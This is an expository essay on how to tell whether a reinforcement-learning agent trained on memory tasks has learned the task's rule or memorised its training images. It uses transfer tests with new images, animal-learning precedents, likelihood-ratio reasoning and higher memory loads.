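# Testing whether a reinforcement-learning agent has learned a task's structure or its training images: transfer to new images and higher memory loads

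## What the test has to decide

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, by reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as an image, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and sometimes a numerical reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as the function that turns the agent's internal state into an action, and the aim of training as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. An episode is one run from a fresh start to an end point, after which the agent usually resets its internal state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training repeatedly makes small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes.

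The amount of reward an agent collects after training does not show how the agent collects it. Suppose an agent must answer whether a picture has appeared before. It may have learned the structure of the task, meaning the rule that fixes the correct response whatever the pictures are, or it may have learned something about the training pictures. On those pictures, the two can produce identical scores. In a transfer test, the experimenter tries to distinguish them by switching learning off and running the trained agent under conditions it did not meet in training, such as held-out pictures or longer delays. Psychologists have long tested animals in much the same way. How to interpret a good result depends on what else could have produced it, so the experimenter starts by identifying the alternative explanations.

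### When the current image is not enough

In many environments, the agent can observe only part of the state. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the same view of a door could come from many places, each of which may require a different action. A policy that uses only the current observation does worse there than it could if it also used the history of observations and actions, or a compressed record of that history. A crude way to include history is to feed the network the last few frames together, but this fails when the relevant frame is older than those. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from step to step, so it can use information from further back.

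Memory tasks are the extreme case of this, because the current image alone doesn't help the agent choose the right answer. Suppose each photograph appears exactly twice in an episode, and the agent must answer whether it has appeared before. For a photograph of a kettle, the correct answer is "no" the first time and "yes" the second. A policy that receives only the current image must respond the same way both times (or with the same probabilities, if it picks at random), so it averages 50% however large the network is. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* If two situations look the same at some point but require incompatible actions, any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents at that point.

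Four tasks of this kind matter most here. In delayed matching, the agent sees a sample image and, after a delay, one or more test images. It earns reward for picking the test image that matches the sample or, if there is only one, for answering "same" or "different". In change detection, the agent sees two images separated by a variable delay and has to indicate whether the second differs from the first. In continuous recognition, the agent sees a series of images and indicates whether each one has already appeared in the episode, so the set of old images grows as the episode continues. Arbitrary visuomotor mapping pairs each object with a direction of gaze, such as up or left, that the agent can't infer from the object itself. When the object reappears in the same episode, the agent earns reward for looking in that direction.

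*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) built the last three into a simulated psychology laboratory, where the agent stands in front of a virtual monitor and responds by looking at things. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reused them and added a task close to delayed matching, in which the agent sees a handwritten digit, then sees the same digit among three others and has to indicate where it is.

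### Four ways to earn the same reward

In Psychlab the agent earns 1 for each trial it completes correctly and 0 on every other step. The agents that Leibo and colleagues had in mind did not understand language, so reward had to convey the whole task, as it does for a laboratory monkey. Training therefore does not favor the rule over any other policy that earns the same reward on the training trials. Leibo and colleagues chose laboratory tasks partly because richer game worlds allow several solution strategies at once. Tighter tasks reduce the number of strategies, but at least four remain.

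One is a lookup table that stores an answer for each combination of training images. A neural network can approximate such a table in its weights, which is what memorisation means here. An agent that memorises answers for pairs of images still needs memory in the ordinary sense, because it has to remember the first image until the second arrives. But its table has no entry for any image outside the training set.

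An agent with a similarity rule compares the current image with whatever it has retained from the episode and answers "yes" when the two are close enough. How close two images are depends on the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers for the rest of the agent to use. A familiarity rule is looser and pools the match over everything retained, without picking out any one earlier image. This sort of behaviour has long been known in animals. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) cites Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at the original bell and at sounds resembling it.

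A shortcut is a cue that predicts reward during training but is not part of the task's rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account of the problem, illustrates it with stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small three-layer network learned to tell them apart and did well on new images with the same arrangement, but it dropped to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned positions. Shape, position and size (stars have more white pixels) all fitted the training data, so the network could not tell from that data that shape was the one that mattered. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. A memory task could contain a timing shortcut if the code that builds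 the trials happens to leave a slightly longer gap before images that do not match.

The agent could also have learned the task rule the experimenter intended, which is to compare the two images, answer "same" if they are the same, and ignore everything else.

Geirhos and colleagues rank decision rules by how far they generalize. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts work on those examples but fail on data from a different source, while the intended solution works there too. The lookup table clearly overfits. The similarity rule is harder to classify because how far it generalizes depends on the new images, as a small calculation shows.

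### A toy case with twenty images

Take a same/different task with 20 training images. The agent sees one image, waits, sees another, and answers. There are 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs, of which 20 are "same" and 380 "different", so a table with 400 entries is a perfect policy. (The experimenter has to present the two kinds of trial equally often. If all 400 pairs came up equally often, an agent that always answered "different" would score 95%.)

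With 20 new images, the table has no entry for any of the new pairs, so the agent that relies on it guesses and scores 50%. An agent that has learned the task rule still scores 100%, provided its encoder can tell the new images apart.

The similarity rule lands in between. Say the agent answers "same" whenever the distance between the two encoded images is below some threshold. On "same" trials the distance is about zero, and the answer is right. On "different" trials it is wrong whenever two different images happen to fall within the threshold. If *q* is the share of different pairs for which that happens, then

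accuracy = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − *q*) = 1 − *q*/2.

If training left the threshold at a value where *q* was 0 for the original 20 images, the agent's score on new images depends on how similar they are to each other. If the new images are photographs of assorted objects and 10% of the pairs of different images fall within the threshold, the agent scores 95%. If they are 20 photographs of brick walls and 80% of those pairs fall within it, the agent scores 60%. The 10% and 80% are invented for illustration, but the scores follow from the formula. If *q* is also 0 for the new images, the similarity rule scores 100%, just as the task rule does. New images that are as well spaced as the old ones can therefore rule out the table, but they can't distinguish the similarity rule from the task rule.

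For identical images on a flat screen, a similarity rule with a tight enough threshold seems close to being the task rule. In Psychlab, however, the monitor sits inside a 3D world, and any shift of gaze changes the picture that reaches the network. An agent there cannot require an exact match, so every workable policy has to tolerate some difference between views of the same image. A test can find out whether that tolerance suits the task in general or only the images the agent trained on.

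Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, ran a real version of the swap, using image classifiers that learn from labels instead of reward. They had ten same/different problems, each with its own type of shape. They trained a six-layer network with a method that tunes the starting weights for quick adaptation to related tasks, and it was almost perfect on new examples of the shape types it had trained on. They noted that it might still have memorised shallow properties of those shapes, so they retrained it ten times, leaving out a different type each time, and tested it on the missing type. Accuracy was around 95% or better for seven types and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, but above chance even on lines, the worst type. This is decent evidence against a table, though a little less clean than a transfer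 test with learning switched off, because the method gives the network a handful of labelled examples in each episode before it answers.

### What each policy predicts

The table below gives each policy's expected score when the experimenter changes one thing and leaves the rest as in training. Chance is 50%.

| Policy | New images, similar in kind | Images with different statistics | Higher memory load | Cue removed |
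|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | About 50% | About 50% | Longer delay: unchanged while the first image is still in memory. More items: falls towards 50% | Unchanged |
| Similarity rule | High | Anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how closely the encoder packs the images | Falls as items accumulate | Unchanged |
| Shortcut | High if the cue is still there | High for a cue in the timing; about 50% for a cue in the old images | High if the cue is still there | About 50% |
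| Task rule | Near 100% | Near 100% while the encoder can tell the images apart | Near 100% until memory gives out | Unchanged |

An agent that has learned a shortcut, such as relying on the length of the gap before the second image, passes every test that changes only the images, no matter how strange the new ones are. Only removing the cue exposes the shortcut, and the experimenter can do that only after thinking of the cue.

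The entry for the lookup table under "more items" follows from how fast the number of possible sequences grows. With 20 images, there are 400 ordered pairs but 3.2 million sequences of five (20⁵). A table of whole sequences soon becomes too large for training to fill, so an agent that still does well on long sequences is probably not using one.

Higher load also makes the similarity rule less accurate, even if the agent forgets nothing. In continuous recognition, suppose each retained image has a 2% chance (again invented) of being close enough to a brand-new image to trigger a false "yes", independently of the others. With 5 images retained, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 50 retained, it is about 64%. An agent that follows the task rule but forgets old items will also score worse as the load rises, so telling the two apart requires looking at the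 type of error. The similarity rule produces false alarms on new images, whereas forgetting produces missed repeats.

A strategy can also depend on the memory load. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents with different kinds of memory at settings between those used in training (interpolation) and beyond them (extrapolation). An agent with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, transferred most flexibly. Another agent succeeded only at interpolation, which the paper interprets as a sign that its strategy was closely tied to its training environment's parameters. Such an agent could handle any picture and still fail on a longer sequence, so success in one column of the table does not guarantee success in the next.

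### Why a real agent may match none of them

The four policies are convenient extremes. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, treat rule use and similarity as two ends of a continuum. A learner at the rule end uses as few of an object's features as the task requires, while one at the similarity end uses many or all of them.

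The obvious version of their test cannot distinguish a learner that follows a rule from one that judges by overall similarity. Suppose colour alone decides an object's name, so green things are "daxes" and purple things are "feps". A learner sees a green diamond and a purple diamond, and then has to name a green circle. The rule-follower answers "dax" because the circle is green. The similarity-follower also answers "dax", because the circle shares its colour with the green diamond and its shape with neither training object. Adding a purple circle, a "fep", to the training set separates the two learners. The rule-follower still answers "dax", but the similarity-follower has no clear answer, because the green circle matches the dax in colour and the new fep in shape. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a learner relies on overall similarity.

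Dasgupta and colleagues compared models on a simple problem with points in a plane. They found no drop for a linear model, which can only follow a rule of this kind, and a large drop for a model that relies on similarity to stored examples. Neural networks fell between the two, and larger networks behaved more like the similarity-based model. For a memory task, this suggests that wholly new images may be too easy a test, and that images sharing misleading features with the ones in memory are more informative.

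A network may also run more than one policy at once. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse a learner whose training labels mostly follow a rule, with the rest assigned at random and not marked as random. With enough spare capacity, the same model can both apply the rule to new cases and recall the random labels, although the two aims compete in many of the settings they study.

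Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, observed something like this mixture during training. They trained small networks to produce a table of numbers by a fixed rule, and attached four random binary digits to each answer. No rule could predict these digits, so accuracy on them measured pure memorisation. Early in training, accuracy on the training tables was roughly the sum of accuracy on unseen tables and accuracy on the random digits. This is consistent with a partly learned rule and partial memorisation both raising the training score, though Lee and No treat the sum as a diagnostic and not as an exact division. Neither of these studies uses reward, so applying their results to reinforcement-learning agents is an extrapolation, but policies trained by reward probably also combine rule learning with memorisation.

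Mixing makes intermediate scores hard to interpret. An agent that scores 80% on new images in the toy task could be following a similarity rule with *q* = 0.4, or it could be applying the task rule on 60% of trials and guessing on the other 40%, since 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8. These two strategies produce different errors, which a single percentage doesn't show. The similarity rule fails only on "different" trials with lookalike images, while guessing causes errors on both kinds of trial.

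### How much a pass can prove

Taylor and colleagues warn against equating successful generalisation with any one underlying mechanism, since several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The warning can be made quantitative with a likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the agent uses the task rule, divided by the probability of the same result if it uses a rival policy. By Bayes' rule,

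odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | rule) / P(pass | rival).

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an agent with the task rule passes the test with probability 0.9, allowing for a weak encoder or bad luck, and its best rival passes with probability 0.6. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so if the agent passes, someone who began at even odds should be 60% confident that it has the rule. That gain barely justifies running the experiment. If the best rival instead passes with probability 0.1, the ratio is 9 and the same person should be 90% confident, even though the agent's performance may be identical in both cases.

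The test has to separate the task rule from its strongest rival, because beating a weak one can look more impressive than it is. Suppose all four policies have a prior probability of 25%, and the chance of passing a new-image test is 0.9 for the task rule, 0.6 each for the similarity rule and the shortcut, and 0.05 for the lookup table. After a pass, the probability of the lookup table falls to about 2%, but that of the task rule rises only to 42%, with similarity and the shortcut at 28% each. It is then fair to conclude that the agent does not just memorise its training images, but the claim that it has learned the rule is still more likely false than true.

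Repeating a test with a ratio of 1.5 five times would give a combined ratio of about 7.6 if the repeats were independent, which is still less than the ratio of 9 from a single stronger test. Five sets of new photographs are not independent tests, because an agent that uses a timing cue to pass the first set will pass the other four the same way.

The most useful tests are ones where the rule and the rival strategy give opposite answers. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Shanks and Darby in which people learned whether various foods caused an allergic reaction. The hidden rule was that a pair of foods had the opposite effect to each food on its own. Participants who knew only that two foods each caused a reaction then had to predict the effect of the pair. Some predicted a reaction, as they would if they judged by similarity, and others predicted none, as the rule requires. Someone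 who judges by similarity has almost no chance of passing this test by accident.

The prior odds still have to be chosen. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology, and advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result. This seems a wise default, given how often networks have turned out to use shortcuts. It is less helpful for ranking all four policies, because it is not obvious that storing a table of 400 answers is a lower-level ability than following a one-line rule. The prior odds should also depend on the size of the training set. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks learned to predict sequences from a fixed collection of random processes, and when the collection was small, they did so by identifying which of the known processes had produced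 the sequence. This suggests setting higher prior odds that an agent has learned its training images if it trained on 20 of them than if it trained on many thousands.

Experimenters can measure how likely a rival strategy is to pass the transfer test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running simple baselines that cannot use the intended features, such as nearest-neighbour matching, to see whether they do surprisingly well. For a memory task, the experimenter can write a similarity agent by hand, set its threshold on the training images, and run it on the transfer test before testing the trained agent. If the similarity agent scores 95% on the new images, the experimenter needs to choose different ones.

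## Choosing the new images

An image can be new to an agent in several ways. After training on photographs of kitchenware, the agent might be shown a kettle it has never seen, its first picture of a horse, or a pattern of coloured noise that resembles no photograph. It may succeed with one kind of image and fail with another, and each kind helps to rule out different rival policies.

### Grades of novelty

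The smallest change is to take new images from the same source as the training images. For example, an experimenter could take 2,000 photographs from one collection, train the agent on a random 1,000 and test it on the rest. As in the toy case with twenty images, a good score rules out the lookup table but usually not the similarity rule, since two photographs picked at random from a large collection rarely look alike. A good score also rules out shortcuts that depend on particular files, such as a stray watermark on one photograph, but not shortcuts that work across the whole collection, because those also work on the test images.

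A larger change is to introduce new feature values or new categories. An agent trained on red and blue shapes gets green ones, or an agent trained on animals and tools gets vehicles. This can expose a policy that compares categories instead of images. If the training set has one photograph per category, comparing categories and comparing images give the same answer on every trial, so both earn the same reward. An encoder that learned only to sort the training categories may then give all vehicles nearly the same code. The test in which Gupta and colleagues left out one type of shape makes a change of this size. A stricter test shows two different members of one category in the same trial. Shetty and Kreiman (2026) include this case in the rules for their working-memory model in *Déjà View*. Two different chairs do not count as a match, so a model that compares categories gets the trial wrong.

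The largest change is to switch to images with different statistics, for example from photographs to abstract patterns or the letters of an invented alphabet. Any shortcut that relied on the colours, textures and edges common to photographs no longer works. The similarity rule passes only if its old threshold happens to suit the new set. The task rule may fail too, because an encoder that has only processed photographs may turn fifty noise patterns into nearly identical lists of numbers.

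A pass on very strange images is much more informative than a failure. Suppose an agent that has learned the task rule passes such a test half the time, and an agent using the best rival rule passes 5% of the time (both figures are invented). Someone who starts at even odds should be 91% confident in the task rule after a pass, but still 34% confident after a failure. With new photographs from the training collection, the chances of passing might be 95% for the task rule and 90% for the similarity rule. A pass would then raise that person's confidence in the task rule only from 50% to 51%.

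Running a trained agent on another image set takes little compute, so the experimenter can use all three grades of new images and see at which grade the score drops. None of the three will reveal whether the agent relies on a timing shortcut.

### What the animal experiments established

The practice of testing on new images comes from animal psychology. In 1949, Harry Harlow ran what Medin (1972) calls the first experiment designed specifically to study transfer between problems in monkeys. He gave the monkeys 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects. One object covered food and the other covered an empty well, and they changed sides at random between trials. The monkey could only guess on the first trial, but the outcome showed which object to choose for the rest of the problem.

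The monkeys needed many trials to learn the early problems, but in later ones they chose correctly on the second trial more than 95% of the time. *Structure learning in action* interprets this as learning the structure of the task, in which one object earns a reward and the other does not. A stored preference for particular objects could not have produced this accuracy, because the objects were new in each problem. Each problem was in effect a small transfer test, although the monkeys kept learning throughout, unlike an agent with frozen weights.

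Harlow's experiment did not show how much variety an animal needs before it transfers. Anthony Wright, Jeffrey Katz and colleagues measured this with a same/different task, and Wright and Kelly (2017) summarise the results in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*. Training started with 8 pictures, which make 64 ordered pairs, and the animals took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn them. The experimenters then tested the animals on new pictures, doubled the training set, retrained the animals and repeated the cycle.

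After training on the first 8 pictures, monkeys and pigeons scored 50% on new ones, which is chance. Their scores rose as the training set grew. Monkeys reached full transfer, doing as well on new pictures as on training pictures (80–85% correct), after training on 128, and pigeons after 256. Clark's nutcrackers, relatives of crows, scored 66% on new pictures after the first 8 and reached full transfer at 128. Magpies also reached full transfer at 128, according to *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017).

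One explanation is that a bigger set makes memorisation too difficult. With 8 pictures, an animal that learns in 3,000 to 4,000 trials gets roughly 50 to 60 attempts at each pair, which is plenty to memorise them. With 128 pictures there are 16,384 pairs, and with 256 there are 65,536. But *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) found that the nutcrackers' score on new pictures rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training pictures, so each doubling added about the same amount. The curve shows no sudden switch from memorising pairs to using a rule, at least when averaged over birds.

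The larger sets came later in training, so longer practice might have explained the improvement. To check this, the researchers kept some pigeons on the original 8 pictures for just as long and tested them at the same points. Those pigeons never transferred to new pictures. One monkey on the same schedule improved for a while, then fell back to chance.

Starting with a small training set also seems unnecessary. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues started three groups of pigeons on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The birds that started on 32 learned them as quickly as earlier birds had learned 8, and transferred better than those earlier birds did after they too had trained on 32. The groups that started on 64 and 1,024 learned only somewhat more slowly and also transferred better. Adding images is usually much easier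 when training an agent than when training a pigeon.

These experiments set a useful standard: accuracy on new pictures should match accuracy on the training pictures. They are less helpful on memory, because both pictures were on the screen when the animal made its choice. The new pictures were also chosen to look different from each other, so an animal using a fairly loose similarity rule could have shown full transfer.

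### Harlow's task for a recurrent agent

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, adapted Harlow's task for an agent trained by reward. The agent first had to hold its gaze on a cross at the centre of a simulated screen. Two photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, then appeared on the left and right, and the agent chose one by turning towards it. One photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. Each episode repeated the same pair for up to ten trials, with the sides shuffled, and the next episode used a new pair. A perfect agent guesses on the first trial, for an average reward of 0, and then receives 1 on each of the other nine.

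The training photographs came from a set of 1,000. For the test, Wang and colleagues drew from a separate set of 1,000 that the agent had never seen and set the learning rate to zero, which froze the network's weights. The agent could still learn within an episode, as the task requires, because its recurrent network received its last action and last reward as inputs and could carry them forward in its hidden state.

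A network with a single LSTM and one with two stacked LSTMs were each trained from many random starting points, or seeds. With the best settings, 43% of seeds for the stacked network and 26% for the single one reached ceiling, measured at episode 100,000. These figures measure how reliably training works, not performance on the held-out photographs. Because a seed that never learned the task has nothing to transfer, a report on such an agent needs both the share of seeds that learned the task and the transfer score of those that did.

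One successful stacked agent chose the rewarded photograph on every trial from the second onwards, whichever one it had picked first. Wang and colleagues describe this as an implicit understanding of the task's structure. Even before any transfer test, the training design ruled out a simple table of good and bad photographs as the explanation, because each episode assigned the reward afresh and the same photograph could bring a reward in one episode and a penalty in another.

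The held-out photographs therefore mainly test the encoder, which could have learned to tell apart only the 1,000 training photographs. They are the mildest kind of novelty, so an agent that matches images loosely would also do well. The group later reported success on a harder version in which one photograph recurs and the other is new on every trial. When the recurring photograph is the bad one, the agent has to recognise it and choose an image it has never seen, so it cannot succeed by preferring familiar images. It could still recognise the recurring photograph by a loose match.

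### How much training variety an agent needs

Training variety matters for agents too, and in the classic measurements they needed far more than 128 training levels to generalize well. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a number. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. They also used a maze game in which the agent sees only the cells around it and needs memory to explore well. The table gives some of their scores out of 100, with the training score before the score on new levels.

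| Training levels | CoinRun, three-layer network | CoinRun, deeper network | Mazes, deeper network with an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | not run |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap. For the three-layer network it shrinks from 33 points with 100 levels to 12 with 4,000 and under 2 with 16,000. Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting below 4,000 levels as substantial. For most of the range, the training score falls as the score on new levels rises, so choosing the agent with the highest training score would mean choosing the one that does worst on new levels.

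The figure of 4,000 depends on the network. With that many levels, the deeper one had a gap of less than 2 points. The maze agents needed many more levels. Their gap was still 12 points with 16,000 mazes and fell below 1 only with 64,000. Memory may be part of the reason, as Cobbe and colleagues suggest that having to store and recall past experience makes generalisation harder. But the mazes also differ from CoinRun in other ways, and in a third game, where the agent also used an LSTM, overfitting lasted only up to around 4,000 levels.

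When the supply of levels is unlimited, every level is new to the agent, and the training and test scores are nearly equal. The same would be true of a memory task that never reused an image. Its training score would already measure the mildest form of transfer, so the experimenter could save the held-out sets for images from new categories or with new statistics.

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) is closer to the present problem because it tested agents on images rather than levels. The agent started at the centre of a masked image. Each move uncovered a small square, after which the agent guessed what the image was, and it earned 1 for a right answer within 100 steps. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. On MNIST, the agent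 still did better on training images than on new ones even after training on 10,000 images. The gap was larger than for a comparison model that saw the whole digit at once, probably because one digit can produce many different partly uncovered views. By contrast, in Acrobot, a simple simulated control task, training on about 10 different starting conditions was enough for good generalisation.

They also replaced the digits' labels with random ones. A larger network learned the random labels for all 10,000 training images perfectly, and it could not generalise to new images. Reward training can therefore make a network memorise 10,000 arbitrary answers, about as many as there are ordered pairs of 100 images. An agent that scores perfectly on a same/different task with 100 training images may only have memorised the answer for each pair.

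These results are from 2018 and 2019. The monkeys already had a working visual system, but the agents started from random weights and had to learn both to see and to do the task from the same limited set of images. Many current systems avoid this by starting from a pretrained encoder. The model in *Déjà View* uses DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on a large image collection, and keeps the encoder's weights fixed. Shetty and Kreiman trained the rest of the model on 1,920 photographs. When it had to match a sample to a test image with no delay, its accuracy on photographs outside that set was 92.5%, with equal weight given to matching and non-matching trials.

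That model learned from correct answers rather than reward, so its results can't directly replace the older curves. Still, they suggest that the older numbers reflect the difficulty of learning to see more than the difficulty of learning a rule. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue more generally that models trained on naturalistic data generalise in qualitatively different ways from models trained in simplified settings. A cleaner test would train the same agent with and without a pretrained encoder, on image sets of increasing size, and compare the two curves.

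### Splitting and matching the image sets

If a collection has several photographs of each object, splitting the files at random can put views of the same object in both the training and test sets. With five photographs per object and half the files assigned to training, the chance that none of a test photograph's four companions is in the training set is about (½)⁴, or 6%. The agent has therefore trained on another view of the object in about 94% of the "new" photographs. Splitting by object avoids this overlap because all five photographs go to the same set.

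Splitting by photograph is a reasonable second best when nobody has labelled the objects. Shetty and Kreiman did this, counting all crops and altered copies of a photograph as one image so that they could not end up on opposite sides of the split. They acknowledge that they did not establish whether their sets contained near-duplicates or several photographs of the same physical object.

To find near-duplicates, researchers can run every image through an encoder, find the closest training image for each test image, and inspect the closest pairs by eye. This works better than comparing files byte by byte, which catches only exact copies because resizing a picture changes the file. With 1,000 images in each set, the search takes a million comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds. The search is worth repeating with the agent's own encoder, because two images that look different to a person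 may be almost identical to the agent.

The same distances can help interpret the test results. If accuracy falls steadily as the new images get further from the training images, the agent is probably relying on resemblance. Wright and Katz checked this in their animals, using people's ratings of how similar the pictures were, and found little or no correlation between similarity and accuracy.

New images can also be harder to tell apart. If the test set contains more lookalikes than the training set, the score will drop even for an agent that has learned the rule, and if it contains fewer, a weak agent will seem better than it is. To match the sets for discriminability, the experimenter can compute the distance between every pair of images within each set, compare the two distributions, and swap images until the distributions match. The closest pairs matter most because they cause most of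 the false matches.

Judging images by eye is risky. Carvalho and Lampinen describe a long dispute over whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a brain region, to pick the odd object out of a set. Some researchers thought it mattered only for "complex" objects. Other researchers later ran the earlier experiments' pictures through pretrained vision models. People needed the region for the sets that a model alone couldn't solve, but not for the others. The models could solve some of the sets that researchers had labelled complex, but not all of them.

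Encoder distances also predict human memory errors fairly well. In *Scaling models of visual working memory to natural images*, Bates, Alvarez and Gershman (2024) analysed an experiment in which people saw a computer-generated room and then had to find it on a wheel of 360 gradually changing versions. They used the similarity between versions to predict which trials people would find hard. Predictions based on the features of a network trained to match pictures with captions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's errors, compared with 0.70 for raw pixels and 0.24 for average colour. Part of this correlation arises because some wheels had much more widely spaced images than others, but the best networks also did better than the simple measures among wheels with the same spacing. Features like these are a sensible way to match image sets when the experiment includes people, though distances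 in the agent's own encoder are more relevant when only the agent is tested.

Images also differ in memorability, meaning how often viewers recognise them when shown them again, and encoder distances may not fully capture this. A simple design controls for every kind of difficulty without measuring it. Half the agents train on set A and are tested on set B, and the other half do the reverse. The following scores are invented to show how this works.

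| | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 95 | 80 |
| Trained on B | 89 | 86 |

An experimenter who ran only the first row would report a gap of 15 points. In the second row, the agents did 3 points better on the new set than on the set they were trained on. If the effects of novelty and difficulty add up, novelty accounts for the average gap, (15 − 3)/2 = 6 points, and the other 9 points in the first row come from set B being harder.

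Each new image should appear in only one test trial if there are enough images. Animal researchers insist on this because an animal can learn the right response to a test picture after a few rewards. An agent with frozen weights can't learn this way between episodes if its hidden state resets, but it can still adapt within an episode. Reusing images also makes the result less certain than it looks, because even 1,000 trials with the same 20 images provide little evidence about performance on other images.

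Both pictures in a test pair should be new. If one comes from the training set and the other doesn't, the agent can answer "different" because only one is familiar, without comparing them.

The experimenter's choices can also leak information. Shetty and Kreiman call their results exploratory because they had already examined the photographs they tested on. An experimenter who repeatedly adjusts the agent after seeing its transfer score gradually fits it to the held-out set. Keeping one set of images unopened until the design is final avoids this.

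### When the encoder may have seen the images

If an agent uses a pretrained encoder, an image left out of reward training may still have appeared in the encoder's pretraining data. The experimenter controls which images are used in reward training, but an outside company or laboratory usually chose the pretraining images, and there may be hundreds of millions of them. Shetty and Kreiman say they did not establish whether any of their images overlapped with their encoder's pretraining data. Their photographs came from COCO, a widely used public collection, so some overlap would not be surprising.

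How much this matters depends on which alternative policy the test is meant to rule out. A frozen encoder that never trained on the memory task can't contain a lookup table for it, so if the agent passes on held-out photographs, that is still evidence against memorisation by the parts that did train on the task.

Overlap is more of a problem for claims about how far the agent's ability extends. The encoder may be unusually good at separating images it has processed before. If it has processed both the training and held-out images, it will separate both sets well, and the gap between them will be small. The agent could still do much worse on images that are also new to the encoder, and the experiment would not show this.

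An agent built on a large vision-language model may have learned the rule before it received any reward, because its pretraining text may well include descriptions of delayed matching and Harlow's experiments, or the code of a published benchmark. In that case, even perfect transfer to new images would not show that reward training taught it the rule.

One response is to use images that can't have been in the pretraining data, such as photographs taken after the data was collected or pictures generated from random numbers that the experimenter keeps private. Generating the images also lets the experimenter control difficulty. The experiment that Bates and colleagues analysed used generated rooms sampled from a circle in the generator's space, and a wider circle gives rooms that are easier to tell apart. Each image is new but rooms are a familiar category, so this fixes only the mildest grade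 of the problem. Abstract patterns from a newly written program go further, though the experimenter still needs to check that the encoder can separate them.

Another approach is to keep the images familiar and make something else difficult. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) does this with a more recent task similar to the masked-digit task. It uses MNIST because current vision-language models recognise its digits almost perfectly when they can see the whole image. When ten models could see each digit only through a small moving window, they did much worse, often because they failed to combine the glimpses or stopped looking too early. Unfamiliar images can't explain these failures, since the models could recognise the complete digits. The design can reveal a weakness in memory or exploration, but a good score would not show that an agent can handle new images.

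With a vision-language model, the experimenter should also run the whole transfer test before reward training starts, using the same instructions and the same new images. If the model scores 88% before and 90% after, nearly all of its ability came from pretraining. If it scores 50% before and 90% after, reward training produced the improvement, and it makes sense to investigate what the agent learned.

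## Raising the memory load

An agent can handle new images and still depend on other settings of its training, such as a two-second wait or a list of eight pictures. To test for this, the experimenter raises the memory load, so the agent must remember more, or for longer, than in training. A drop in the score is harder to interpret here than in an image test, because most memories have limits and even an agent that follows the task rule will probably fail at some load.

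### What each kind of load strains

The simplest way to raise the load is to add items. This requires more storage and makes it harder to track which item belongs where. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on word lists of varying length. As the lists grew, people made more errors, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely by giving a word that wasn't on it. They still remembered the words but not where each one belonged. An agent might therefore do well on long lists in continuous recognition, where it only needs to know whether an image has appeared, but badly in arbitrary visuomotor mapping, where it has to link each object to a direction.

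More items also mean more to search and compare at test. According to *A major role for retrieval and/or comparison in the set-size effects*, which examines change detection in people, extra items impair performance less when a cue during the delay marks the ones that matter. Because the cue appears after the items have gone, it can't help people store them, so part of the impairment must come from retrieving or comparing items already stored.

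If the screen stays blank, a longer delay mainly strains retention. A recurrent network updates its hidden state at every blank step, and each update can distort what the state holds. Distractors fill the delay with other images, so the agent has to keep them from overwriting the sample and also remember which image was the sample. Frequent updating requires the agent to discard old information, as when each new instruction cancels the last one.

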